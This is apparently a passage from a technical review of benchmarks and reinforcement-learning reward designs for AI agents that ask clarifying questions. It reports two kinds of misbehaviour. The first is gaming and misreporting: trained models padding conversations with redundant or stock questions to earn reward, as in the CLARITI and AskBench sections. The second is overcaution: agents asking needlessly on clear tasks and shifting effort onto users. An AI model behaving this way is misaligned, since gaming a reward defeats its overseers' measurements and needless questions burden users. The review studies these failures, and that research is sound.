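| Gemini 3.1 Pro, metric | 100% / 33% | 67 | 70% / 0% | 70 |
| GPT-5.4, metric | 100% / 87% | 13 | 0% / 0% | 0 |

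With the open prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions on every task, unclear or complete. Its behavior would look perfect in a test that had only unclear tasks. On the complete target tasks, 88% of its questions were about style. On the complete metric tasks, Gemini 3 Flash mostly made requests that went beyond clarification, such as asking for advice on modelling.

The strict prompt helped some models a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash almost stopped asking questions on complete target tasks but still asked on nearly all the unclear ones. GPT-5.4 asked fewer questions on both kinds of task, and its selectivity stayed at 29 points.

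Signal detection theory separates two things that can change here: how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) and how much evidence it needs before it responds (criterion). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use it to study when models decide to act, for instance by calling a tool. For questions, the standard formulas become:

sensitivity = *z*(*A*) − *z*(*C*)

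criterion = −½ × [*z*(*A*) + *z*(*C*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A high criterion means a reluctant agent. On the target tasks, GPT-5.4's sensitivity is about 1.2 with the open prompt and 1.3 with the strict one, so the strict prompt mostly made it more reluctant. Gemini 3 Flash's sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 3.8. These figures are rough because each rate comes from at most 51 tasks.

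Selectivity mixes sensitivity with readiness to ask. An agent that asks on 50% of unclear tasks and 2% of control tasks has a sensitivity of about 2 and a selectivity of 48 points. If it becomes readier to ask and these rates rise to 84% and 16%, its selectivity rises to 68 points but its sensitivity stays the same. Accuracy can also change without a change in sensitivity. When Dong, Hu and colleagues trained models to act more readily, sensitivity didn't change significantly, but accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in models that had been too ready. A developer who claims that training improved an agent's judgement should therefore publish its ask rates on both unclear and control tasks.

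*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how an instruction to ask affects agents when most tasks are clear. Its benchmark has 45 ambiguous and 156 clear office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The 11 models tested asked for unnecessary clarification on 2.6% to 17.3% of the clear tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, but it was also the least likely to act on an ambiguous request without asking, doing so 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate and acted without asking on 40% of the ambiguous tasks.

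In a further experiment on 115 of the tasks, the researchers told agents to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. The share of GPT-5.4's runs with an unauthorised change fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share that met the goal also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. The second drop amounts to 19 tasks, all of which must be among the 70 clear ones, because the ambiguous tasks have no goal that an agent could fail to meet. The test doesn't simulate the user's reply, which in real use would often have been "yes, go ahead". A test made up only of ambiguous tasks would have shown the fall in unauthorised changes but not the clear tasks left unfinished when agents stopped to ask.

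A single task can also contain its own controls. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 search problems for *When Search Agents Should Ask*, each a chain of steps of which some are ambiguous and others may be clear. A question at a clear step counts as a false alarm, so an agent can't score well by recognising that a problem has a gap somewhere and asking about every step. A reminder to watch for ambiguity raised the share of steps judged correctly in all ten models compared, including from 57% to 73% for Kimi K2.6. Without the reminder, Qwen3.6-Max hardly asked and was right on 52% of steps, which suggests that about half the steps are clear. Simply asking more often therefore probably couldn't have produced these gains. Better detection didn't always lead to better answers. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 61% to 71% on detection, but its share of correct final answers slipped from 39.8%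 to 38.9%.

### Details the agent could have looked up

A request can be incomplete and still need no question. If someone asks an agent to book their usual restaurant, the request omits the name, but their past reservations show it. A test that counts every omission as a reason to ask would reward redundant questions in such cases. Of the questions Li and colleagues logged, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated.

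*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this distinction. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and starts with a log of 3,051 things the phone's fictional owner has done. The 130 tasks omit two kinds of detail: inferable details, which follow from the log, and ask-only details, which only a simulated user can supply. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the restaurant is inferable, and the time and party size are ask-only. Fifty-four tasks have no ask-only details, so they work as control tasks for an agent that reads the log.

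A language model splits the agent's messages into separate requests for information and matches each one to an ask-only detail, if there is one. The researchers then calculate:

recall = ask-only details obtained ÷ all ask-only details

precision = ask-only details obtained ÷ all requests made

The numerator of precision counts details, not questions, so repeating a good question lowers precision, which it does not do in the published Ask-F1 formula. Splitting messages into separate requests also prevents an agent from having five requests counted as one. Questions about details the agent could have inferred count as misses, as do irrelevant and repeated questions.

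The seven models asked very little, sending between 0.08 and 0.35 messages per task. They obtained 11 to 44% of the ask-only details and had a precision of 60 to 77%. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 92% of the required actions but getting only 48% of tasks fully correct for Jordan.

The researchers then made two models go through a clarification phase before starting work. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54% and its recall from 26% to 85%, while its precision fell from 60% to 43%. These percentages imply that the model made about 48 requests over the whole test without the phase, of which 29 were useful, and about 226 with it, of which 96 were useful. It finished 19 more tasks with the phase, making about nine extra requests for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a user minds answering, but the test measures both the extra requests and the extra tasks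 finished.

Giving an agent more of the log improved its precision, since it had fewer reasons to ask about Jordan's habits. But the agent didn't get better at noticing what was missing from the log. Qwen3.8-27B obtained 34% of the details available only by asking when it had no log, and 21% when it had the full log.

### Deciding that a gap is real

All these rates depend on the tasks being labelled correctly. The main evidence for HiL-Bench's labels is that agents fail without the missing facts and can succeed with them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) uses tasks from LHAW, which sorts gaps in information into outcome-critical, divergent and benign, according to whether leaving them open changes what agents produce. Agents have little reason to ask about a benign gap.

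Stoisser and colleagues had language models and people check four things: that at least two readings of the task are plausible, that they remain plausible after looking at the data, that choosing between them changes what a competent solver would do, and that the editing removed nothing else. The second check is hard to pass. To keep agents from identifying the right column by its statistics, the researchers gave the false column the same distribution of values and tried to make it equally easy to predict. In 44 of 51 tasks, the two columns' predictability scores were within 0.10 of each other on the scale they used.

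For iPrefBench, eight reviewers checked whether each detail was correctly labeled as inferable or ask-only. Where the log gave mixed evidence about a habit, they edited it until it supported one answer. They also tried to choose ask-only values that differed from an app's default setting, so that an agent could not succeed by accepting what was already on the screen. This makes the labels more clear-cut than they would be in real use, where people's habits are often mixed and the default is often what they want.

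People don't always agree with careful labels. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a check in which three annotators judged whether tasks needed clarification. Where they reached a clear majority, they agreed with the benchmark on 10 of 13 ambiguous tasks and 40 of 48 clear ones. An agent that followed the majority exactly would ask on 77% of the tasks labeled ambiguous and 17% of those labeled clear, for a selectivity of 60 points. That is close to the most the best models could have scored. Gemini 3.1 Pro held back on 80% of ambiguous tasks and asked needlessly on 17% of clear ones, so its selectivity was at most 63. The sample of 13 ambiguous tasks is small, but it would be unwise to treat the 37 points between 63 and 100 as room for improvement.

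Careful editing can also leave traces. In the metric tasks of Ambig-DS, a stock phrase such as "a standard evaluation procedure for this task" replaced the real scoring rule. An agent trained on these pairs could learn to ask whenever it saw such a phrase, and score 100 points for selectivity without understanding why the metric mattered. No one has reported an agent doing so. As a partial safeguard, *Task Success Is Not Enough* recommends that anyone who trains on its tasks, which come from 47 templates, keep all tasks from the same template together in either the training set or the test set.

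### Questions missing from the answer key

Annotators can't foresee every sensible question. Suppose the answer key for the London booking lists only the date, and the agent also asks whether the user wants a return ticket, as a travel agent would. In HiL-Bench the agent would get the reply "irrelevant question", and its precision would fall. An agent that resolves all four blockers in a task and asks one good question that isn't on the list gets an Ask-F1 of 89%, the same as if that question had been nonsense. In *LHAW*, graders likewise flag any question about information that the benchmark's makers did not remove.

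Some questions are useful even when no details are missing. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, some users asked to review an action before the agent took it. Agents asked a question in 78% of these cases, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead. Scoring questions by whether they supply missing details would count those confirmations as wasted, even though the user had requested them.

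The simulated user also has no information to draw on when it is asked an unlisted question. Ning and colleagues checked 89 of their simulated user's replies and found two that its information about Jordan didn't support. Both came in tasks with no ask-only detail, where the simulated user had to improvise an answer to an unplanned question.

In a published comparison, these errors mostly make precision look worse than it is, though they can also change the ranking if one model asks more unlisted questions than another. They could be more harmful in training, because an agent that loses reward for asking about the return ticket will tend to stop asking about it, and may instead learn which kinds of gaps annotators tend to plant.

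The remedy is to read the questions that match nothing in the key. Stoisser and colleagues had a language model sort the questions agents asked on complete tasks, and checked some of the labels by hand. Most questions were needless, but one category, for real gaps in the specification, covered 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on complete target tasks. A developer can add such gaps to the key, or leave those questions out of the count, before using the score to compare or train agents.

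## Rewarding the question itself

A score becomes a training reward when a program computes it for every attempt and feeds the result into training. A common procedure is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, often eight, and the program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

adjustment = (reward for this attempt − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

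The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes the choices that led to a positive adjustment more likely and those that led to a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the London booking, with 10 points for the right date and 1 point off for asking a question. It asks in two attempts and gets 9 each time, guesses correctly in one and gets 10, and guesses wrongly in one and gets 0. The average is 7. Training reinforces the lucky guess more than either question, but the wrong guess is 7 points below average, which more than cancels that effect, so on balance the model learns to ask.

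Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small bonus a large influence once a model does the task reliably. Suppose all four attempts book the right date and one also earns a bonus of 0.05 for its question. That attempt gets an adjustment of about 1.7, the same as if the other three had failed. If all four attempts get the same reward, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

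Training directly on Ask-F1 is difficult because a model's attempts can all earn the same reward. An attempt that finds no blocker scores zero, so a weak model can make eight attempts and score zero on each. The score also arrives only at the end and doesn't show which question helped. Elfeki and colleagues therefore split it into smaller rewards that the agent receives along the way, a technique known as reward shaping.

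### Paying for each gap found

Their reward has two parts:

reward for a question = +0.3 if it targets an unresolved blocker, −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one

reward at the end = blockers found ÷ blockers in the task

The total is the sum of all the question rewards plus the reward at the end. If a question has a probability *p* of hitting a blocker, the first part alone makes it worth asking when:

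0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 25%

But each hit also raises the reward at the end by 1/*b* in a task with *b* blockers. The condition is then:

(0.3 + 1/*b*)*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.1 ÷ (0.4 + 1/*b*)

With four blockers the break-even probability is about 15%. With three it is 14%, and with five it is 17%. Unlike the threshold for Ask-F1, it doesn't move as the agent's score changes, and the tenth useless question takes away as much as the first. The two scores can therefore disagree about the same behaviour, as they do here on a task with four blockers:

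| Behaviour | Ask-F1 | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Asks 1 question, finds 1 blocker | 40% | 0.55 |
| Asks 16 questions, finds 4 blockers | 40% | 1.0 |
| Asks 50 questions, finds 4 blockers | 15% | −2.4 |
| Asks 4 questions, finds 4 blockers | 100% | 2.2 |

The shaped reward penalizes an agent that asks 50 questions much more heavily, and such an agent would score higher by asking nothing. It also prevents agents from gaining reward by repeating good questions. But it still allows moderate over-asking, because each blocker found earns 0.55 in total, enough to offset the penalties for five useless questions.

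The formula also sets the final reward to zero if the agent finds no blockers. Elfeki and colleagues describe this rule as a guard against agents that avoid asking, but it has no effect because the fraction would be zero anyway. An agent whose questions hit less often than the break-even rate would still get the highest reward by asking nothing. None of the ten models on the paper's leaderboard fell below that rate. Their lowest question precision in either kind of task was 17%, so the reward encourages models like these to ask more questions.

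The reward does not depend on finishing the task. An agent that finds all four blockers and then submits an empty file gets 2.2, the same as one that uses the answers to solve the problem. Perfunctory questions can therefore earn full reward, as long as they match the list of blockers.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others in each of two domains, SQL and software repair. Precision and recall both rose on the new tasks, and Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points for SQL and 17 for software. They report that pass rates rose too, but give no figure. The model could evidently use many of the answers without being rewarded for using them. With only 30 tasks in each test, one more success would raise the pass rate by 3.3 points, so modest gains would be uncertain.

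The skill also transferred between domains. A model trained only on SQL tasks asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than habits specific to one domain. The rise in precision supports this conclusion, because asking more questions at random would have lowered precision. But annotators followed the same seven rules for both sets of tasks, planted the same three kinds of gap, and put at least three gaps in every task. A model could have learned from one set that every task has several gaps and what those gaps tend to look like, then used that knowledge on the other.

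The researchers could help separate these explanations by testing the trained model on the complete versions of the tasks, which they already had. They don't report such a test, so nobody knows whether training also made the model ask when nothing was missing. They don't report any gaming either.

### Deductions for answering early

*When and What to Ask* rewards correct answers as well as questions. Its benchmark, AskBench, turns ordinary exam questions into short conversations. In one half, a language model removes details from the question. For example, "a 65-year-old man with a history of diabetes and hypertension" who has acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain, and a checklist records the missing age, medical history and other details. In the other half, the model inserts false claims that the assistant should correct before it answers.

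A larger language model plays the user and also acts as judge. On each turn it decides whether the assistant has asked or answered, and which items on the checklist a question targets. The rewards are:

| Turn | Assistant's behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some items | 0.8 |
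| Before the last | Asks about every item | 1 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last | Asks another question | −2 |

The paper doesn't specify how it combines rewards from different turns, and the best strategy depends on this. If it adds them, asking about three items one at a time earns a total of 2.4, while asking about all three in a single question earns 1. The assistant would then score higher by splitting up its questions, even though the user would have to reply three times. If it averages them, the single question scores higher, at 1 compared with 0.8.

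Under either rule, the published formula rewards redundant questions, because it checks which items the latest question covers, whether or not the user has already supplied them. Suppose an assistant has three turns and gets every missing detail on the first. On the second turn, it can answer and lose 2, ask an idle question and lose 0.8, or repeat its first question and gain 1. If it repeats the question and then answers correctly, it earns 1 on each turn. If it answers as soon as it can, it earns 1 and then loses 2. The training code may handle this case differently, for instance by treating any answer as the end of the conversation.

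The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one on missing details and the other on false claims. The first copy's accuracy on its own task rose from 33% to 62%, and the share of its answers given after it had obtained every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%. It asked a redundant question in 3% of conversations, up from 0.3%.

The second copy's behaviour was closer to what the formula would predict. On the test with false claims, 89% of its answers came after it had corrected every claim, up from 19% before training, but it asked at least one redundant question in 46% of conversations, up from 0.8%. Its accuracy rose only from 44% to 55%. The copy trained on missing details reached 63% on the same test, although it made fewer of the corrections that the second copy was rewarded for, and it asked redundant questions in less than half as many conversations.

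This suggests gaming but doesn't prove it. The researchers describe the extra questions as a trade-off between caution and efficiency, and they did not vary the reward to test what caused the questions. In one of their examples, a user believes that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion. The assistant explains that this is wrong, then asks whether the user meant metformin, and gives the full answer only after the user confirms. An assistant that loses points for answering early has a reason to add a question like this, even when it could have corrected the mistake and answered in one message.

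After training, the models also asked questions about clear requests. On a separate set of tasks labelled vague or clear, the original model asked questions on 65% of the vague tasks and none of the clear ones. The copy trained on missing details asked on 94% of the vague tasks and 37.5% of the clear ones, and the copy trained on false claims asked on all of the vague tasks and half of the clear ones. Selectivity, the difference between the two ask rates, fell from 65 points to 57 and 50. All the published rates for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight such tasks, and the fall could come from three or four of them. A fall is still to be expected from the training, because every conversation in it began with an altered question and answering at once always lost points.

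The part of the reward given for asking questions was also less reliable. When the researchers had three language models judge the same 50 conversations, each pair agreed at least 96% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but 60 to 80% of the time on earlier turns, where the judge has to match questions to the checklist. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test how the results depend on the sizes of the rewards.

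### A judge's mark for the question

A checklist takes work to write, and it limits the reward to gaps that someone foresaw. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, did without one. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to book hotels, trains, taxis and restaurant tables, and had a language model mark each question it asked:

total reward = format reward + question reward

The model earns the format reward of 1 by writing its reasoning and then its question between the right markers, with partial credit if it produces only one of the two. The judge considers whether the question is relevant, clear, specific, connected to the conversation and helpful, then adds 1 for a good question or 0 for a poor one. The judge's instructions also require a 0 when there is no question.

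The model can therefore earn the full 2 points only by asking a question. If the user has already given every detail and the model rightly decides to book, it gets partial credit at most. The simplest way to maximize the reward is to end every turn with a polished, specific and plausible question. Neither part of the reward depends on whether the answer is useful or the booking succeeds. The training dialogues did little to correct this, since the researchers built them around requests that needed clarification.

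Even so, the trained model did much better at the actual task. In conversations with a simulated user, it met all the user's requirements 46.2% of the time, up from 25.6%. The average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Conversations should have become longer if the model had merely learned to pad them with questions.

The gain doesn't show that this reward is better than other ways of teaching the same skill. The researchers also trained the model by direct preference optimization, which replaces the reward with pairs of examples, in this case a dialogue that succeeded after clarification and one that failed without it. This model succeeded 45.7% of the time, and its results varied by about 3 points between runs, so the half-point difference between the two methods means very little. The examples of useful clarification in the training data may account for most of the improvement.

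Acikgoz and colleagues analyse the reward mainly through training curves. The format reward started low and soon reached its maximum, while the judge's marks started higher and also levelled off early. Questions were initially about ten tokens (words or parts of words) long and grew steadily longer, as did the reasoning before them. The researchers take this as a sign of richer, more complete questions, which fits the higher success rate. But a judge that gives higher marks to detailed questions would produce the same curve whether or not the extra detail helped.

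Their examples of the model's reasoning can also be read two ways. Early in training, the model wrongly decided it had all the information it needed. Later it wrote that it should confirm the user's travel plans "to avoid any mix-ups". That could be good judgment about an unclear request, or a reason for asking that would fit almost any request.

Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they included no penalty for unnecessary questions and warn that the reward could encourage long or repetitive ones. They don't report seeing this, but they also don't measure how often the model asks questions when the user's request is already clear. The shorter conversations are therefore the main evidence that it doesn't ask too many.

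### Averages over a set of questions

A judge's single mark can hide the reason a question scored well. Vijayvargiya and colleagues split the mark into four parts when they trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes the questions a simulated user answers before a coding agent starts on an incomplete bug report. Running that agent for every set of questions would have made training very slow, so the researchers rewarded the questions instead:

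non-redundancy = 1 − redundant questions ÷ all questions

diversity = 1 − similar questions ÷ all questions

answerability = questions that the full report answers ÷ all questions

relevance = average weight of the kinds of information requested

The reward is the average of the four scores. A set that falls below the threshold at any stage gets zero, and the judge doesn't evaluate it further. The judge checks non-redundancy first because questions about stated facts are easy to answer and would otherwise raise the answerability score.

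The relevance weights come from an experiment with 700 incomplete reports, in which the researchers estimated how strongly each kind of information predicted the coding agent's success. Details of the error, such as an error message, got the highest weight, 0.34. Details of how to implement the fix got 0.18, and links to outside sources got 0.07. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the order is approximate.

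All four parts are averages or shares, and none measures how much of the missing information the model obtained. This gives the model an incentive to ask too little. One fresh, answerable question about the error message scores 0.34 for relevance and 1 on each of the other three parts, for a reward of 0.835. If the model adds an equally good question about implementation, the relevance score falls to 0.26 and the reward to about 0.82. The model loses reward for asking the second question even though the answer might determine whether the fix works.

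Training didn't lead to this extreme. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned by imitation to ask 1.5 questions per report, and afterwards it asked 3.0. On 250 test reports, the results were:

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
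| CLARITI without answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| CLARITI, full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions; its 1.2-point lead amounts to only three bugs. Much of this efficiency seems to come from choosing better subjects to ask about, since 26% of CLARITI's questions concerned the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. CLARITI could still improve considerably, as the simulated user could answer little more than a third of its questions.

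The table also shows why answerability would be a poor reward by itself. A slightly higher share of the imitation model's questions were answerable than the finished model's, but it asked half as many, so it obtained less information and fixed far fewer bugs. Answerability was still a necessary part of the reward, because without it the coding agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, little more than with no questions at all. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that questions the user can't answer harm the coding agent by filling its context with useless material.

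They describe two ways the model exploited an incomplete reward. When nothing penalized redundancy, it asked about facts that had already been stated. Without the diversity part, it settled on stock questions, such as requests for version numbers, that scored well for almost any bug. This is the clearest account of gaming from any of these projects, but it gives no measured rates, and the published comparisons remove only the answerability and relevance parts of the reward. The imitation model already had both habits, so the account supports the claim that an incomplete reward let them persist and earn reward, but not that it created them.

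The researchers only partly measured over-asking. They counted questions and checked them for redundancy, but every report in the test was missing information, so the results don't show how often CLARITI would ask no questions about a complete report. In one case CLARITI asked none, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the user could not answer. The researchers suggest that CLARITI's behavior in this case was a by-product of penalizing bad questions.

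### Charging for the user's effort

The last design treats questions mainly as a burden that has to pay for itself. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model with a method they call PPP, whose reward has three parts:

total reward = completion + interaction + preferences

Completion measures how well the agent did the task, either finding the functions in a program that need editing or answering a difficult research question. For interaction, the simulated user classifies each question by how much effort it takes to answer. A question is low-effort if the original, detailed request contains the answer, medium-effort if the user can't or won't answer, and high-effort if the user has to look beyond the request, for instance by reading the code. The agent loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each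 high-effort one, and gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. The third part adds 0.05 if the agent follows the user's stated preferences, such as asking one question at a time, and deducts points if it doesn't.

A good question earns most of its reward through better work. Suppose that a low-effort answer would raise the expected completion score by *g*, and that the question otherwise turns out to be medium-effort. Leaving the small bonuses aside, the agent gains on average if:

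*p* > 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + *g*)

If the answer would add 0.3, the break-even probability is 25%, or 62.5% if failure would mean a high-effort question. If the answer would add nothing, no probability is high enough. The threshold therefore falls as the answer becomes more valuable, which can't happen with fixed rewards for meeting a checklist.

An agent can still collect reward easily. The effort classes depend on the detailed request, so a question about something the user has already mentioned counts as low-effort, and an agent could ask any number of these without a deduction. Under one of the preferences, the user wants at least three questions, and the agent loses a full point for each one missing. When one question would supply all the missing information, the agent therefore does best to add two easy ones.

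The training formula also limits each attempt's total to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the group average. This stops the small bonuses from separating attempts that completed the task perfectly. However, an attempt that fails completely gets 0 whether it asked no questions or ten exhausting ones, so the deductions mostly affect training when the agent has earned some completion reward to lose.

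Sun and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the reward removed. In the table, "interaction" is the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user, and "preferences" is the share of sessions with a question from the agent in which it did as the user wished. A session also counts as high-effort if the agent asked nothing about a vague request and then failed, because the user has to find and correct the mistake.

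| Training reward | Code: completion | Code: interaction | Code: preferences | Research: completion | Research: interaction | Research: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Completion only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| No interaction reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
| No preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
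| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

Training for completion alone worked as well as the full reward on the code tasks (56.8 against 56.3). The extra rewards changed how the agent treated the user, and it behaved well mainly in the ways the reward covered. For example, without the preference reward, its compliance with a simple request to write its questions in JSON fell from 100% to 30%.

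Leaving out the interaction reward also led to more questions that the user found hard or impossible to answer. Sun and colleagues call this model "lazy" because it relied on the user for information instead of finding it itself. This is an observed case of responsibility shifting, but it arose because the agent wasn't penalized for demanding effort from the user, not because it was rewarded for good questions. With the full reward, medium-effort questions rose at first and then declined, while the average number of questions rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 per session. That is too few to suggest that the agent was exploiting the lack of a penalty for easy questions.

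Unlike the HiL-Bench, SpeakRL and CLARITI experiments, this one compares vague requests with complete ones. The share of sessions in which the agent asked a question rose from 50% to 100% on vague code requests and stayed low on complete ones. The agent may have become slightly worse at repairing software, since its success rate on 100 complete repair tasks fell from 55.8% to about 53%, a difference of roughly three tasks.

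This result on complete requests is better than AskBench's, possibly because the rewards differed. One in 13 of PPP's training prompts was complete, and an agent that answered such a prompt without asking could earn full marks. AskBench's models trained only on altered questions and lost 2 points for answering immediately. The two projects also used different tasks and models of very different sizes, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the reward. Retraining AskBench's models with some complete questions, and without the deduction for answering them immediately, would test this directly.

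## Rewarding what the answer changes

A reward can depend only on what the user's answer changes, not on the question itself. The simplest version rewards only the finished task, so nobody has to write a checklist or instruct a judge. If an agent gets 10 points for booking the right Friday and has a 50% chance of guessing which one the user means, asking about the date raises its expected reward from 5 points to 10. A perfunctory question about seats adds nothing.

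### Finding the question that helped

The difficulty is that training has to work out which of an agent's many messages led to success. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, studied this with eight environments, called gyms, most of which include a simulated user. In TelepathyGym, for example, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to find out which person, animal or object the user has in mind. A correct guess earns 1 and questions earn 0. (Some of the other gyms also reward questions directly. TravelGym gives 0.2 for one about a relevant preference.)

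Suppose an agent plays this game four times and wins twice, so the group average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. If each message gets credit only for its own reward, a winning guess gets an adjustment of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1. Every question gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1, including the questions that made the winning guess possible. Qian and colleagues found that training with this scheme quickly collapsed.

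Their best results came from giving every message in an attempt the same credit. When an attempt succeeds, a useful question is rewarded, but so is any idle question in the same attempt. Idle questions appear just as often in failed attempts, so these errors should cancel out over a long training run, though they slow learning.

Reducing a reward by 20% for each turn that came before it also helped. A correct guess after two questions then scores 0.64, and one after three questions scores 0.51. This penalizes every question without anyone having to judge it. If the right Friday is worth 1 and a question settles the date, an agent that asks first scores 0.8, so asking raises its expected score only when it is less than 80% sure. The trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.57 across the gyms with this discount and 0.51 without it.

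The trained models did even better with people. In TelepathyGym, the larger model's success rate rose from 56% with a simulated user to 78% with human players. Some of that gain came from hints that people included in their answers, whereas the simulated user said only yes, no or maybe.

Rewarding only the result also means that in many groups of attempts, every attempt gets the same reward, and the model learns nothing from those groups. *InfoPO* reports that early in training, they made up 31 to 42% of groups on two benchmarks, and 76 to 81% on a harder one with long customer-service tasks.

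*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model chose documents to read before answering a question and was rewarded only for its final answer. The model improved for a while, then began to break the required output format. By step 150 every attempt broke the format and got the same penalty, so the model had no signal to return to it. Training stayed stable when Dou also rewarded the model for each document that made the correct answer more probable. However, Dou compared only two attempts at a time, which makes ties much more likely than comparing the usual five or eight.

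### Scoring an answer by its information gain

Dou's extra reward is a form of information gain, which measures how much an answer raises the probability given to the correct result. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) applies it to questions an agent asks the user. Its method, CIGAsk, trains Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on queries about financial tables, passages of text and general knowledge, while GPT-4o simulates the user. In one example, the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

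When the agent asks a question and gets a reply, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the probability of the correct answer twice:

gain = log *P*(correct answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, given the conversation without the reply)

The logarithm is the natural one. Li, Wu and Meng limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3. In the London booking, the correct answer might be "the 11th", with these results:

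| What the reply does to the probability of "the 11th" | Gain | Gain within limits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it from 50% to 99% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Leaves it at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises it from 5% to 90% | 2.89 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Lowers it from 50% to 20% | −0.92 | −0.5 | −0.15 |

The lower limit keeps a few bad questions from training the model to stop asking altogether. *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards search queries in a similar way, found that occasional large negative gains dominated parts of the training and that the agent searched less and less.

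Because the logarithm measures ratios, a reply that raises the probability from 1% to 2% earns the same 0.21 as one that raises it from 50% to 100%. If the right booking is worth 10 points, the first improvement is worth 0.1 points and the second is worth 5. The gain also doesn't depend on the stakes, so a question about a nonrefundable ticket earns no more than one about a free reservation.

CIGAsk compares each question's gain with the gains of other questions in the same group of attempts before combining it with the score for the final answer. If two attempts ask about the date and gain 0.68 each, while another asks about seats and gains 0.02, the adjustments are +0.7, +0.7 and −1.4. Training therefore discourages the seat question even though its gain was slightly positive. The comparison also largely cancels the multiplier of 0.3. Because the adjustments add up to zero, this part of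 the reward mainly teaches the model which questions to ask and has less influence on how often it asks.

### A bonus for asking at the right time

A gain can only be calculated for a question that the agent has asked. Before reinforcement learning, CIGAsk's models had learned by imitation to give better answers, but they asked no questions at all on PACIFIC, the set of queries about financial tables. Li, Wu and Meng therefore added a bonus that depends on whether the dataset labels the query as unclear:

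| Query | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus ignores what the agent asks. To see what it encourages by itself, let *q* be the share of unclear queries and take an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart:

average bonus for always asking = 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.6*q* − 0.3

average bonus for never asking = −0.3*q*

Always asking scores higher than never asking when 0.9*q* is greater than 0.3, which means that more than a third of the queries are unclear. In PACIFIC, 16% of queries are unclear, so always asking averages −0.20 and never asking averages −0.05. In AmbigNQ, the general-knowledge set, 79% are unclear, so always asking averages +0.17 and never asking averages −0.24. If a model can't tell which queries are unclear, the same bonus can teach it never to ask on PACIFIC and always to ask on AmbigNQ.

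Changing the size of the bonus doesn't move this threshold. A reward of 0.3 for staying silent on clear queries would raise it to one half. The group comparison can also move it towards one half. When nothing else separates the attempts, dividing by the standard deviation gives the 0.6-point gap on unclear queries no more weight than the 0.3-point gap on clear ones. Both datasets are far enough from these thresholds that the conclusion stays the same.

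*BAPO* (2026) studies another kind of deference, training search agents to say "I don't know" when they can't find an answer. When that reply earned a flat reward of 0.5, the model gave it 53.1% of the time, compared with 16.8% under the full method, and its accuracy fell drastically. CIGAsk's bonus is safer because the model loses points for asking about a clear query, but the bonus requires a label for every training query.

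### What CIGAsk learned

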